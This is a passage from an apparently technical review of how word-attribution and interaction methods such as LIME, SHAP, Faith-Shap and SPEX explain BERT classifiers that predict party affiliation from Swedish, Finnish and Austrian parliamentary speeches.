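| Moderates, top | left-wing government, poverty alleviation, benefits dependency, of peace, able to work | expenditure area, the budget bill, employment tax credit, unemployment insurance, tax increases |
| Moderates, bottom | as, one (in both grammatical genders) | high quality, beautiful, classic |
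| Social Democrats, top | the deliberation, moderate-led, "kd" (the Christian Democrats), the tax cuts, the bourgeois parties | the budget bill, labour market policy, a name for the Moderates, youth unemployment, tax cuts |
| Social Democrats, bottom | have, of, for | together, "u", lady |

The two rankings order the same 1,456 words, but they have no top-five words in common for the Moderates. Both leave in some uninformative words. "The deliberation", a procedural term, came first for the Social Democrats.

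Three of the top five Social Democratic words in the normalised ranking refer to opponents. This is partly a failure of masking, but the policy words show the same pattern. The Social Democrats' list includes "tax cuts" and the Moderates' list includes "tax increases", presumably because each party attacks the other's proposals. Reading the lists as party programmes would therefore reverse the two parties' positions on tax.

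"The budget bill" ranks first for the Social Democrats and second for the Moderates in the PCA ranking. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the parties mention it in different contexts, which a list of single words cannot show. One likely difference is whether the party is presenting a budget or criticising it. Both parties led governments during these years, and the researchers balanced the number of speeches by party but not by government and opposition.

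### Reading keywords in context

The fourth step is a *keyword-in-context* search, a long-established tool in text analysis that prints every occurrence of a word with a fixed number of words on each side. Saynova and colleagues used 20. They wanted evidence of *construct validity*, meaning that the list measures what it should, in this case whether a speech is typical of a party. A list that looks right has only *face validity*, which depends heavily on who is judging it.

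Their example is "labour market policy", from the Social Democratic list. In one extract, the speaker says many measures are needed, including a good business climate, a new labour market policy and more training. In the other, the speaker wants a good labour market policy for people who need special support, but sees no intrinsic value in placing young people in a programme if they could get a job anyway. Saynova and colleagues read both as calls for more regulation of the labour market, and so as typical of the Social Democrats.

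The extracts fit that reading, but a Moderate could plausibly have praised the business climate or made the remark about young people. A stronger check would also print the Moderates' uses of the same word and ask readers to sort the extracts by party without being told which party each came from. Context shows how a speaker used the word, but not whether the classifier relied on that use, since a neighbouring word may have changed its effect. The method is of little help with "also", which would produce thousands of extracts.

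The search is well suited to "the budget bill", though, because a reader could go through each party's extracts and quickly see whether the difference lies in policy, in the party's role or in nothing a person can detect.

### Comparing the lists with SP-LIME

Saynova and colleagues also ran SP-LIME, which picks a few texts whose explanations together cover the most important words. It picked 20 speeches, nine by Social Democrats and 11 by Moderates. The ten strongest words in the first speech were mostly "is", "the", "as", "to" and "we", and only "NATO membership" and "the coalition government" had any political content. "We" appeared twice because the software counted the capitalised form as a separate word. Some explanations further down the list were more recognisable, such as the 12th, which included "middle income earner", "deregulations" and "tax cuts".

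They conclude that SP-LIME puts too much emphasis on stop words. However, they did not compare how many predictions changed when each method's top words were deleted, and they leave tests of faithfulness to future work. The comparison therefore favours their lists on readability but does not show which method better describes BERT.

### Political vocabulary and accuracy

The last Swedish result links the kind of words in an explanation to the classifier's success. For each of the 2,000 speeches, Saynova and colleagues summed the PCA positions of LIME's ten strongest words. A positive total meant the explanation leaned towards political vocabulary.

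| Explanation leans towards | Speeches | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political vocabulary | 211 | 186 | 88.2% |
| General vocabulary | 1,789 | 1,413 | 79.0% |

With samples of this size, the true difference is probably between 4 and 14 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the result is only a correlation, because nobody altered the speeches to test for a causal effect. A speech on unemployment insurance may be easier to assign to a party than a speech on road safety. Its subject would then produce both the political words in the explanation and the correct label, and making the classifier rely more on political words would not necessarily improve it.

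In almost nine out of ten speeches, the explanation leaned towards general vocabulary, which both rankings put at the bottom. A political scientist who read only the top of the lists would therefore learn about the words in a small minority of explanations.

Saynova and colleagues suggest that policy cues may be more robust than habits of speech, because a single active member can shape those habits.

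### Finland: topics, style and one very active Green

A study of the Finnish parliament gives that suggestion some support. In *Do all politicians sound the same?*, Tarkka, Elo and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish eight parties, using 252,389 speeches that 605 members gave between 2000 and 2021. They removed the chair's speeches and speeches of 12 tokens or fewer, and replaced party names with a placeholder. They kept speeches in Swedish, Finland's other official language. Most of these come from the Swedish People's Party.

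FinBERT, a BERT model for Finnish, had a macro F1 score of 0.66, averaged over five random divisions of the data. (Macro F1 is the plain average of the parties' F1 scores, so a small party counts as much as a large one.) A support-vector machine based on word counts scored 0.58. Tarkka and colleagues attribute the difference to BERT's ability to use context, but they had removed the stop words from the support-vector machine's input. They later found that FinBERT relied partly on function words, so some of the eight-point gap may come from those words. Testing a linear model with the stop words left in would show whether it does.

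The Swedish People's Party was the easiest to identify because of its language, with an F1 score of 0.79. The Finns, a populist party, followed with 0.70, and the other six parties scored between 0.61 and 0.65. The classifier most often assigned misclassified speeches to the National Coalition, the main centre-right party. Many of these speeches were about public finances, taxation or business, regardless of who gave them.

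About 15% of the speeches were too long for the model, which used only the first 512 tokens. Tarkka and colleagues tried keeping the last 512 instead and got very similar scores. This suggests that accuracy depends little on which end is kept, but it is weaker evidence about the cues, since a classifier could do equally well on greetings at the start and on demands at the end.

### Topical and rhetorical cues

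To see what FinBERT relied on, Tarkka and colleagues randomly drew 20 speeches per party from those it had labelled correctly with a probability above 90%. They scored these speeches with a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring tokens to save computing time, so the highlighted passages were often whole phrases. They then read the 160 speeches and sorted the cues into two kinds, rather than combining the scores with a formula. *Topical cues* relate to what a speech is about, such as taxation or the EU. *Rhetorical cues* relate to style or tone and have no direct link to a topic when taken alone. Many consist of function words, adverbs and adjectives.

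The topical cues mostly matched the parties' reputations. They included entrepreneurship for the National Coalition, peat and the names of rural municipalities for the Centre Party, poverty for the Left Alliance, and abortion law for the Christian Democrats. As in Sweden, some cues referred to opponents. Those for the Social Democrats included "bourgeois government" and the names of National Coalition members. The rhetorical cues for the Finns Party included a remark that government members were as easy to fool as children who believe in Santa Claus.

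For the Greens, the strongest cues were words and phrases such as "peculiarly", "precisely" and "so in other words". They came from the playful style of one member, Erkki Pulliainen. He gave 16 of the 20 Green speeches that the researchers read, but less than a quarter of all Green speeches (more than 4,500 out of over 20,000).

The difference arises partly because the speeches were sampled from the classifier's most confident predictions. If the classifier is especially sure about one person, that person will appear in the sample repeatedly. Climate change and environmental protection did appear among the Green cues, and they might have been more prominent in a sample with one speech per member. Such a sample would give a better picture of the party, but it would hide how much the classifier depends on Pulliainen.

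He was an extreme case. Accuracy for individual speakers ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 57%, and its correlation with the number of speeches a member gave was only 0.35. The classifier was right about just 35% of one Centre member's 1,128 speeches and 21% of a Christian Democrat's 896. Members who speak often are easier to recognise on average, but many of them evidently have no distinctive habits, or share them with another party.

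One member's speech can also influence the classifier even if that member doesn't speak especially often. SHAP highlighted the phrase "sen tähden minusta tässä" ("because of that I think here") as strong evidence for the Centre. The exact phrase occurs once in the training data, and a Christian Democrat said it. Its first two words, "sen tähden", occur 1,190 times. Timo Kalli of the Centre said 213 of these, or 18%, and Tarkka and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned his habit. They reached this plausible explanation by counting words after SHAP had highlighted the phrase, which is a good way to use such scores. But other people said the remaining 82%, and the researchers do not report how many of them also belonged to the Centre.

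### Clues that survived masking

Replacing party names with a placeholder left grammatical clues to which party was meant. According to Tarkka and colleagues, the Finns and the Christian Democrats are the only two parties whose names are plural in Finnish. When the placeholder is the subject of a plural verb, the hidden name must belong to one of them. This is a risk in any language where verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers could remove the whole sentence instead, but they would lose whatever else it contained.

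The customary greeting to the chair was a cue for every party at least once, even though nearly every speech begins with it. Small variations in the greeting partly explain this. The Finns Party says "Esteemed chairman" more than other parties do. "Mr" or "Mrs" shows whether a man or a woman was presiding, which narrows down the date. The date can help a classifier because the Finns Party gave far more speeches after its breakthrough in the 2011 election. The researchers have no explanation for why the plain greeting was a cue.

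The cues also showed traces of whether a party was in government or opposition. Praise for the government was among the cues for the National Coalition, which governed for most of the period, and criticism of the government was among the cues for the Finns Party. Tarkka and colleagues had chosen a period in which every party had both governed and opposed, and argue that the classifier therefore could not reliably use these roles.

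### What people relied on

Tarkka and colleagues also asked 438 people to identify the speaker's party for five speeches each and to mark the phrases that had influenced their answers. The speeches came from a set of 100 that were not in the classifier's training data. The first 166 participants were mostly university students, and the other 272 came through Yle, Finland's public broadcaster. People identified the correct party 30% of the time and the classifier 62%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among eight parties.

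| | Classifier correct | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person correct** | 21% | 9% |
| **Person wrong** | 42% | 28% |

At least 80% of respondents identified the party in only six of the 100 speeches. Of these six, one was in Swedish and four contained the party's name, so respondents evidently read some speeches without the masking applied to the training data. This gave them an advantage, but the classifier also had one because it had probably trained on other speeches by the same members. Neither advantage is likely to change the overall result, because the gap is 32 points, but they make the exact size of the gap unreliable.

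Respondents relied mostly on topics, and they often agreed on the important phrase but disagreed about what it meant. In one speech by a Social Democrat, nearly all of the 28 respondents marked a phrase about where the union and the euro were heading. Twelve thought the speaker belonged to the Finns Party, seven chose the Social Democrats and four the Left Alliance. The classifier chose correctly, relying partly on a routine phrase that no respondent marked. Tarkka and colleagues suggest that a nearby reference to a colleague named Koskinen may have helped, since two of the three members with that name were Social Democrats.

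The classifier's sensitivity to style could also cause errors. Most respondents recognised a speech about economic growth as the National Coalition's. The classifier also gave weight to that topic, but assigned the speech to the Left Alliance because it ended with an accusing question to the prime minister.

The researchers combined the phrases that people had marked into a list of each party's most frequent words, leaving out stop words. "Bear" and "carcass" ranked high for the Greens, surely because of one or two speeches about hunting or wildlife. Tarkka and colleagues warn that a list from 100 speeches does not represent the parties. The problems of combining cues are also not specific to neural networks, since people chose the cues here and simply counting them still made words from a few speeches look typical of the party.

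Respondents who rated their political knowledge highly did no better than the rest, although those who felt sure about a particular speech were more often right. Self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for real expertise, so specialists might still do better. But the result suggests that the usual check, comparing a word list with a specialist's expectations, needs actual speeches with known answers.

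Tarkka and colleagues also acknowledge that SHAP can show that a greeting mattered but not why, so one would want "an explanation for the explanation".

### Austria: a classifier tested on new speakers

Sulollari and colleagues used 88,219 speeches from the Austrian National Council and tested the classifier only on members whose speeches were not in the training data. F1 scores for single speeches ranged from 0.59 to 0.64 for the four largest parties after the shortest speeches were removed, and from 0.02 to 0.44 for the five small parties.

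Averaging the probabilities over all of a member's speeches greatly improved the results. The classifier then identified the party of 88.6% of members, with F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.90 for the four largest parties. A single speech is usually about one agenda item, and parties agree on many items. Over dozens of speeches, these subjects tend to balance out, and small differences between the parties add up.

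In the master's thesis behind the study, *Analysing Political Developments by Predicting Party Affiliations from Austrian Parliamentary Speeches*, Sulollari (2026) explains why word counts did worse than BERT. Every party has members who specialise in the environment or in foreign policy, and the agenda determines what they talk about. Logistic regression tended to assign these members to whichever party was best known for their subject. Its member-level scores were 0.78 for the Social Democrats and 0.72 for the Greens, compared with BERT's 0.89 and 0.85. For the right-wing Freedom Party, logistic regression scored 0.87 and BERT 0.88. The two methods used different test procedures, but the one for logistic regression left more speeches for training, so the difference in procedure probably did not cause its lower scores.

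The thesis also reports how accuracy varied with the amount of text the classifier processed at once. After a single pass through the training data, accuracy was 48% with chunks of 128 tokens, 53% with 256 and 57% with 512. Sulollari chose 256 as a compromise between accuracy and speed. The classifier averages its predictions across chunks, so it cannot connect a topic in one chunk with an attitude expressed in the next. This may partly explain why shorter chunks gave lower accuracy.

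### Learning from mistakes in Austria

Sulollari and colleagues looked for political information in the classifier's errors. Some of these were errors in the data. The classifier assigned two members labelled as People's Party to the Freedom Party, and the official records showed that the classifier was right.

The classifier assigned 22 Social Democrats to other parties, 19 of them to the People's Party. Many of the 19 had been ministers in coalitions of the two parties or had entered parliament during one. Sulollari and colleagues conclude that parties speak more alike when they govern together. But the People's Party was never in opposition in these data, so the classifier may have learned to associate the language of governing with that party. This can't fully explain the errors, because the Social Democrats governed with the People's Party both before 2000 and after 2006, but most of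 the misassigned speeches came from the later period. Something other than their role in government must have changed between the two periods.

Two speeches by Claudia Schmied, a Social Democratic minister, differ in a way that appears to be ideological. Both supported all-day childcare, but the classifier assigned the one that stressed parents' freedom of choice to the People's Party and the one that presented childcare as a way to reduce inequality to the Social Democrats. Two speeches prove little, but pairs like this are more informative than a word list because the speaker, subject and role are the same and so cannot explain the difference.

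Other interpretations rest on members' biographies. The classifier misclassified one Social Democrat as a Green, and she had stood for the Greens in an earlier election. Such cases are suggestive, but the researchers looked into the backgrounds of misclassified members, and a determined search will find a plausible explanation for the error in many political careers. A fair test would also count how many correctly classified members had a past in another party.

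The 55 members who changed affiliation usually adapted their speech afterwards. Members who left the Freedom Party for its offshoot BZÖ sounded more like the new party after its foundation in 2005. Timing could explain part of this shift, since all BZÖ speeches in the training data date from 2005 or later and discuss the events of those years. But members who stayed in the Freedom Party did not move towards BZÖ to the same extent, which suggests that timing does not explain the whole shift.

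None of these findings identifies the words responsible. Sulollari and colleagues tried SHAP and discretized integrated gradients, a version of integrated gradients for text that keeps each step of the path close to real words. They report that neither gave meaningful insights. In the thesis, Sulollari adds that she had hoped to offer social scientists the words or phrases that helped identify a speech. Without them, she cannot say whether the parties differ in their use of numbers, questions or adverbs.

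This was a side experiment, reported without settings, examples or a rule for combining the scores, so it is weak evidence that the methods fail on such data. It is still useful, because researchers who get an unreadable list often have little reason to mention it.

### What the three cases share

The two studies with readable results both made choices that favour readable results:

| | Sweden | Finland | Austria |
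|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Test speakers absent from training | Not reported | No | Yes |
| Speeches explained | Up to 2,000, in principle only correct ones | 20 per party, all correct and above 90% | Not reported |
| Treatment of general words | Sorted to the bottom | Kept as rhetorical cues | Not reported |
| Outcome | Two rankings per party | Two kinds of cue | No meaningful insight |

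Confident, correct predictions are likely to contain the clearest cues, and a classifier trained on the same speakers can use their catchphrases. The Austrian classifier had no such help, and its evidence may be spread over so many small differences that no word stands out. That would also explain why it needed a member's whole record to classify them well. The three studies can't confirm this because they differ in language, number of parties and scoring method. Retraining the Finnish classifier on one group of members and explaining its predictions for another would test it directly.

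The results in all three countries reflect conflict between parties. The Swedish lists contain the names and policies of opponents, the Finnish cues include praise and criticism of the government, and the Austrian classifier confused ministers with their coalition partners. Parliamentary speech is largely a response to other parties, so a classifier trained on it will learn whom a party argues with as well as what it wants. A heading such as "words typical of the Social Democrats" does not distinguish between the two, and a reader who knows the country may do so without noticing.

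None of the teams retrained its classifier to see whether the same words would be highlighted again, or edited the highlighted words to see whether the labels changed. The Finnish team trained five classifiers but used them only to average the F1 score. An easy first test would be to replace Kalli's phrase "sen tähden" with a common synonym in every test speech that contains it, and count how many speeches the classifier no longer assigns to the Centre.

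## Effects of words in combination

The phrase "cut taxes" may move a classifier's output towards a party while "raise taxes" moves it away. Word scores hide this difference because each score is only one word's share of the phrase's effect. An *interaction* is the difference between the combined effect of several words and the sum of their separate effects. Measuring interactions shows which words change each other's effect, but a speech contains too many combinations to check them all.

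### Two words

In an otherwise empty text, the interaction of words i and j is

v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅)

where v is the classifier's output for a text that contains only the words in brackets, and v(∅) is its output for an empty text. In the earlier invented example, "cut taxes" scored 1.0, "cut" alone 0 and "taxes" alone 0.2, so the interaction is 0.8. Suppose that the same classifier gives "raise taxes" a score of −1.0 and "raise" alone a score of 0. That interaction is −1.0 − 0 − 0.2, or −1.2.

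In a two-word text, each word's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half of the interaction. "Taxes" therefore gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 in "cut taxes" and 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 in "raise taxes". If the two speeches are equally common, the average score for "taxes" is 0.1, which understates the word's importance. Averaging the absolute scores gives 0.5 but loses the direction. Separate positive and negative totals would show both importance and direction, but not which neighbouring words make the difference. A list of interactions would show that "taxes" adds 0.2 by itself, that combining it with "cut" adds another 0.8, and that combining it with "raise" subtracts 1.2.

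Averaging only over speeches assigned to the party reduces the cancellation, since most speeches in favour of raising taxes drop out. Some remain, because members also attack their opponents for wanting to raise taxes. With two parties, "taxes" would also appear on both word lists, with 0.6 for one party and 0.4 for the other.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the output. In logistic regression, every interaction is zero when measured in z, but when measured in probability, two words with a weight of 1 each have an interaction of −0.08 if the probability starts at 0.50. This interaction arises only because the probability curve flattens near 1, so z is the better scale for measuring interactions.

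### Larger groups and longer texts

Real speeches contain other words, and these can change the interaction. If T is the set of other words present, the interaction of a group of words S is

Δ_S(T) = Σ_L (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(T ∪ L)

The sum runs over every subset L of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of words in S. The alternating signs remove the effects of smaller groups. For two words and an empty T, the formula reduces to the one above.

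Suppose that "cut taxes" scores 1.0 and "not cut taxes" scores −1.0, and that adding "not" to "cut" alone or to "taxes" alone makes no difference. Adding up the effects of the separate words and pairs would then give "not cut taxes" a score of 1.0. The actual score is 2.0 lower, so the three-word interaction is −2.0.

The interaction of "cut" and "taxes" now has two values, 0.8 without "not" and −1.2 with it. In a text of 400 distinct words, each pair has 2³⁹⁸ possible contexts. A single score for the pair has to summarise the interaction across all of them, and the main measures do this differently.

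### Summarising an interaction across contexts

The *Shapley interaction index* is a weighted average over all contexts:

I(S) = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S(T)

where n is the number of words in the text and T runs over every set of words outside S. One can think of gluing the words in S together into one artificial word, adding all the words in random order, and measuring the interaction at the moment when the artificial word joins. For "cut" and "taxes" in "not cut taxes", the two contexts have equal weight, so the index is the average of 0.8 and −1.2, or −0.2.

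Shapley interaction scores don't add up to the classifier's output, because the Shapley values of the single words already do, and the scores for pairs are added to them. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives the example of a model with three features that each add 1, plus an extra c if all three are present. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, a total of 1.5c, although the combination adds only c to the output.

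Their alternative, the *Shapley-Taylor index*, fixes the largest group size k in advance. The score for a group of fewer than k words is its interaction in an otherwise empty text. For a group of exactly k words, the index averages the interaction over random orders of the words, using as context the words that come before every member of the group. Any interaction among more than k words is divided among the groups of size k. In the three-feature model, each pair gets c/3, and all the scores add up to the output.

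Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this favours the largest groups, because smaller ones get no credit for what they do in longer texts. *Faith-Shap* instead picks the scores E that best reproduce the classifier's output for every reduced version of the text. It minimises

Σ_S μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ_T E(T) ]²

where S runs over all the reduced versions and T runs over the groups of at most ℓ words within S. The weights μ are those of Kernel SHAP, so this is the same regression with extra terms for pairs or larger groups, and the scores again add up to the output.

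The three measures give these results for "not cut taxes" when the explanation stops at pairs:

| | Shapley values and interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "cut" | −0.27 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "taxes" | −0.07 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| "cut" with "taxes" | −0.20 | 0.13 | −0.20 |
| "not" with "cut" | −1.00 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
| "not" with "taxes" | −1.00 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
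| Total (actual score −1.0) | −3.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

All three measures describe the same classifier, but they differ even in the sign they give to "cut" with "taxes", because each accounts for the three-word interaction of −2.0 in a different way. If a classifier has no interactions of more than two words, the measures give the same value for every pair.

Tsai and colleagues illustrate their objection to Shapley-Taylor with a team of 11 people. Nobody can do the task alone. In a team of two or more, each person adds 1 to the team's output, and friction within each pair subtracts 0.1. Faith-Shap gives every person 0.95 and every pair −0.091, which is close to this description. Shapley-Taylor gives every person zero, because one person alone achieves nothing, and every pair a positive score. A parliamentary speech contains many words, so it is more like the full team than like one person working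 alone, which is a good reason to prefer Faith-Shap for speeches.

Faith-Shap can still give a pair of interacting phrases an interaction score of zero. Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 if a speech contains at least two of three slogans and 0 otherwise. Any pair of slogans has an interaction of +1 when the third is missing and −1 when it is present. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the Shapley interaction index is therefore zero for every pair, although the output depends entirely on having two slogans. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0, and it gives each slogan 1/3. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each slogan 0. Positive and negative effects can thus cancel within the scores for a single speech, as they can in averages over many speeches.

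*Integrated Hessians* extends integrated gradients to pairs of inputs. It uses second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes as another changes, and adds them up along a path from the baseline to the text. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as the continuous counterpart of Shapley-Taylor. The method avoids running the classifier on texts with missing words, but it needs access to the network's internals and, like integrated gradients, has the problem of choosing a baseline. Since BERT represents each token with 768 numbers, every pair of tokens has 768 × 768 = 589,824 second derivatives to combine into one score.

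### Using interactions to find phrases

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) uses interactions between words to divide a text into phrases. The method starts with the whole text and cuts it in two where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. It repeats this on the pieces until only single words remain. To save computing time, it considers only the pieces next to a possible cut as context, on the assumption that words interact mostly with their neighbours. To score a piece, the method runs the classifier on that piece alone and subtracts the output for the next most likely class from the output for the predicted class.

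One example is a negative review that contains "a waste of good performance". LIME highlights "waste" but does not make clear what happened to "good". The hierarchy identifies "waste of good" as the most important phrase, which shows that "waste" overrides "good". In another review, BERT treats "not a bad" as a unit and correctly predicts a positive label. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in sequence, does not connect "not" with "bad" and labels the review negative because of "bad".

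Chen and colleagues also tested how much the effect of the most important phrase depends on the arrangement of its words. They took the phrase out of each text and put its words back at random positions. BERT's probability for the original label fell by an average of 0.124 for single sentences and 0.103 for full reviews, compared with 0.020 and 0.050 for the LSTM. The probability from a classifier that only counted words would not have changed. Some of BERT's drop may come from broken grammar rather than the loss of a meaningful combination, but the test is good evidence that BERT's predictions depend on word order.

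Nine people then guessed a classifier's labels for 100 reviews from each review's highest-scoring phrase of at most five words. For the LSTM, they guessed correctly 89% of the time with these phrases and 85% of the time with LIME's words. For BERT, the more accurate classifier, they guessed correctly only 75% of the time with the phrases. A short phrase may leave out more of what BERT uses than of what the LSTM uses.

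The hierarchy's pieces always consist of neighbouring words, which is a limitation for speeches. If a member says "the opposition wants to" and then "raise taxes" thirty words later, the hierarchy can only show how the two phrases interact by keeping the whole passage in one piece.

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu introduced in 2020, can group words that are far apart. It measures the interaction of each pair in only two contexts, once with all the other words present and once with all of them missing, and averages the squares of the two results. For "cut" and "taxes" in "not cut taxes", this gives (0.8² + 1.2²)/2 = 1.04, whereas the Shapley interaction index gave −0.2. Squaring keeps positive and negative interactions from cancelling but loses the direction of the effect. The method then merges strong pairs that share a word, so the pairs "not" and "cut" and "cut" and "taxes"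 become one group of three words.

Checking every pair of tokens is slow, even when each pair is tested in only two contexts. A speech of 512 tokens has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, so Archipelago would need more than 260,000 runs of the classifier to check them all. The same speech has over 22 million groups of three tokens.

### Searching for interactions in long texts

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids checking every group of words by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It masks words in patterns based on error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover a message from a noisy signal. Each pattern mixes the effects of many interactions. If few of them are large, most mixtures contain at most one large interaction, and SPEX identifies the words in that interaction from how the output changes across patterns. It then produces a formula that predicts the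 output for any masked version of the text.

They tested the formulas on film reviews and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For each review, they masked words at random 10,000 times and measured how much of the variation in the output a formula accounted for, where 1 is a perfect fit:

| Words in the review | Single words (LIME) | Words and pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
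| 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | Too many pairs | 0.76 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | Too many pairs | 0.71 |

Single words account for more than half of the variation at every review length. In short reviews, adding pairs of words accounts for most of the rest, so interactions matter to this classifier. In reviews about as long as a parliamentary speech, SPEX leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Either the assumption that only a few interactions are large is less accurate for these reviews, or SPEX misses some of the large interactions.

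These figures come from texts with about half of their words masked, so they may overstate or understate the role of interactions in an intact text. Classifying sentiment may also involve more negation and contrast than classifying party does. SPEX also requires a lot of computation. It ran the classifier 35,328 times for a review of 216 to 466 words, so explaining 2,000 texts of that length would take about 70 million runs.

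Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that large interactions come with smaller ones. If "not", "cut" and "taxes" interact strongly, for instance, some pairs of these words should matter too. In a small sample of reviews and captioned images, they removed one word or image patch at a time from each of the strongest interactions. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest interactions.

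ProxySPEX masks words at random, records the classifier's outputs and trains a set of decision trees to predict them. A decision tree checks a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether "taxes" is present and then whether "cut" is present, so it finds nested combinations easily. ProxySPEX then extracts the interactions from the trees. For a text of 400 words, the main tests used at least about 6,900 masked versions, not far above LIME's default of 5,000.

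The method works less well when a large interaction occurs without smaller ones that would help the trees find it. Suppose a classifier gives a high score if a speech contains both or neither of two words, and a low score if it contains just one. Each word has an average effect of zero, so splitting on either word first does not improve a tree's fit. Simulations by Butler and colleagues confirm that the trees do worse on functions of this kind. The researchers needed about 200 terms to describe a classifier's behaviour on one text, and they acknowledge that people find interactions harder to read than word scores.

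*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which also trains decision trees on masked outputs but computes the interaction scores from them much faster. It can then correct the scores using the differences between the trees' predictions and the real outputs. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best regression method.

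The correction is of limited use for speeches because its random error grows with n^(k−1)/m, where n is the number of words, k is the size of the largest group and m is the number of masked texts. For groups of three in a speech of 400 words, m would have to be far larger than 400² = 160,000 to keep this error small. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. Without it, the scores describe the trees and omit any interaction that the trees missed.

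### From one speech to a whole party

A vocabulary of 50,325 words allows about 1.27 billion pairs, and most of them occur together too rarely to average their combined effect. If two words each appear in 1% of speeches, independently, both appear in one speech in 10,000. The 2,000 speeches that Saynova and colleagues set aside for explanations would contain such a pair 0.2 times on average. Even their 108,169 training speeches would contain it only about 11 times, and one or two members might account for most of those.

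Few word pairs recur across speeches, and those that do are often fixed expressions such as "prime minister", or function words that occur in nearly every speech. Frequent pairs also group together different uses of the same words. For example, a speech may contain both "cut" and "taxes" although the speaker wants to cut hospital waiting times. Counting a pair only when its words are close together makes the cases more comparable but leaves fewer of them.

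Interactions can cancel across speeches, just as word scores can. If half of the speeches with "cut taxes" have "not" before the phrase, the average interaction of "cut" and "taxes" is −0.2, which describes neither half. Listing groups of three words would separate the two kinds of speech, but such groups are even rarer than pairs.

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) looks for a small set of features that largely determines a classifier's answer across all inputs, instead of averaging importance scores. A set's score is how often the classifier gives the same label to two random inputs that agree on those features. In the paper's example of a lender's model, income alone is a poor guide to the decision, but income and debt together nearly determine it. A greedy search, which adds the best single feature at each step, can miss such combinations. On neural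 networks, the paper's algorithm found the best set more often than a greedy search did, especially for larger sets.

The guarantee requires features to occur independently, but words do not. A handful of words probably could not determine the party of most speeches, since any given content word is absent from most of them. The result describes the whole model rather than one class, so a researcher would still have to work out which party each combination favours.

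A more practical approach is to measure only a few promising pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this within single texts, using integrated gradients to find the most influential words and measuring interactions only among those, which leaves 190 pairs for 20 words. In a review that began "A crisp psychological drama", the function word "A" had almost no effect of its own on their sentiment classifier's output, but its interaction with "crisp" made up 0.48 of the total change. They suggest that "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review.

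For a party, one could start with 50 words from the class word list, which form 1,225 pairs, and keep the pairs that several members use close together. Choosing the words by absolute score would be sensible, because signed averages could exclude words like "taxes". The classifier then processes four versions of each speech that contains a pair: the original, one without the first word, one without the second, and one without both. The interaction between the two words in that speech is the output for the original, minus the outputs for the two versions with one word missing, plus the output for the version with both missing. With 300 speeches this takes 1,200 runs, and the results can be averaged by member.

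### What the accuracy of phrase models shows

The best evidence that interactions between words matter little for party classification comes from the Swedish study, in which adding two- and three-word sequences to logistic regression made no difference. If phrases such as "cut taxes" carried much information beyond their individual words, the larger model should have been more accurate. Even BERT, which can use far more context, gained only 1.5 percentage points, so single words are evidently almost enough to predict party in these speeches.

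This may not hold in other languages. Many Swedish compounds are single words, including those for "tax cuts" and "tax increases", so a list of single words already contains combinations that would be separate words in English. Phrases are also much rarer than the words in them, so the model may have had too few examples to learn useful weights for them. And sequences of two or three neighbouring words can't represent links between words at opposite ends of a sentence.

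Context appears to have mattered more in Austria, where BERT clearly beat word counts for some parties and became more accurate with longer chunks. Longer chunks also contain more words, so the gain from using them may not come from interactions between words alone.

BERT could rely on phrases even if they added no information in any language. The Swedish comparison shows what a linear model gains from phrases, not whether BERT uses them. Suppose "cut" nearly always occurs with "taxes" in the training speeches. A classifier that scores "cut" on its own and one that responds only to "cut taxes" would then be about equally accurate. They would behave differently on a speech about cutting waiting times, and deleting "taxes" would change only the second classifier's output.

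Logistic regression and BERT had similar accuracy but could disagree on 1.5% to 44.7% of the test speeches. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows why equally accurate models can also have different explanations. In a decision tree trained on data with a strong interaction between two features, one feature's SHAP score depends on the other feature's value as well as its own, which never happens in a linear model.

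Measuring BERT's interactions directly would answer the question better than comparing accuracies. A researcher could mask words in short passages from a few hundred speeches, which would keep the number of word pairs manageable, then fit one formula with single words and another with pairs added, and test both on new masked versions. If the second formula did no better, word scores would adequately describe how BERT handles those passages. If it fitted much better, as it did for the short film reviews, a class word list would leave out a large part of what the classifier does, even if context adds little to its accuracy.

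## Using phrases, rules, topics and written descriptions instead of words

A political scientist would rather read that a party criticises tax breaks for the wealthy than find "tax", "breaks" and "wealthy" scattered through a list of a hundred words. Units larger than a word keep together words that act together, and some also convey what a speaker thinks of a subject. However, longer units match fewer speeches, and the more an explanation reads like ordinary prose, the harder it is to show that the classifier relies on what the explanation describes.

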